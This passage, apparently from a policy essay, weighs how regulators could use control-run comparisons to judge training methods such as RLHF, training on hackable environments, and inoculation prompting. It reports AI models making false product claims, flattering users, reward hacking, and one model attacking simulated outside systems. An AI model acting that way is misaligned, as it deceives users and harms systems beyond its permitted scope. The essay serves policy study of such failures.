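Routine RLHF would mostly be judged by the relative test. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only users' immediate satisfaction made false claims about products nearly six times as common, so a developer using that method would have to change the reward. The flattering GPT-4o update might also have exceeded the limit, and the rule would at least have required OpenAI to measure sycophancy before releasing it.

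Many of the models in the 2026 incidents probably went through RLHF at some stage, so a severe act could still open a case in which someone blames RLHF. The parties would have no grounds to halt RLHF if the control run showed that models trained without the suspected reward attacked outside systems as often as models trained with it.

Training on known hackable environments would fare worse under a severity-based threshold. Hacker-Opus attacked simulated outside systems, while the checkpoint it started from never did so in the same cybersecurity simulations. That difference is enough to suspect the training method, but confirming the suspicion would require a control run with the same amount of reinforcement learning on repaired environments. The control run would also test a broader accusation by Representative Ro Khanna, who told Mission Local that reinforcement learning was "the exact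 issue" behind the OpenAI incident and called for a federal institute to regulate it. If models trained on repaired environments behaved well, the fault would lie in the hackable environments and not in reinforcement learning as a whole.

The June 2026 experiment also used hackable tasks, but it produced no severe act that would open a case against its method. Two developers could therefore describe their methods in the same words and get different results. The parties would have to designate a specific recipe, or they would halt some methods that have produced nothing worse than cheating. Designating a specific recipe is fairer, but a developer could then more easily rename a recipe after a small change.

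Judging by Jose and Stastny's experiment, comparing trained models with control models under ordinary prompts would probably clear inoculation prompting. But prompts resembling the training prompt can bring the misbehavior back, so inspectors should repeat the comparison with such prompts, giving them to the control models too.

If only the inoculated models turned dangerous, the parties could let the developer keep the method, provided the developer blocks the cue or trains the response away. They would have less reason to allow this if ordinary users' requests often resembled the cue. The method also shouldn't be automatically exempt, because the inoculated models were the most misaligned in Golechha and colleagues' small test. The relative test would have to count only hacking that nobody permitted.
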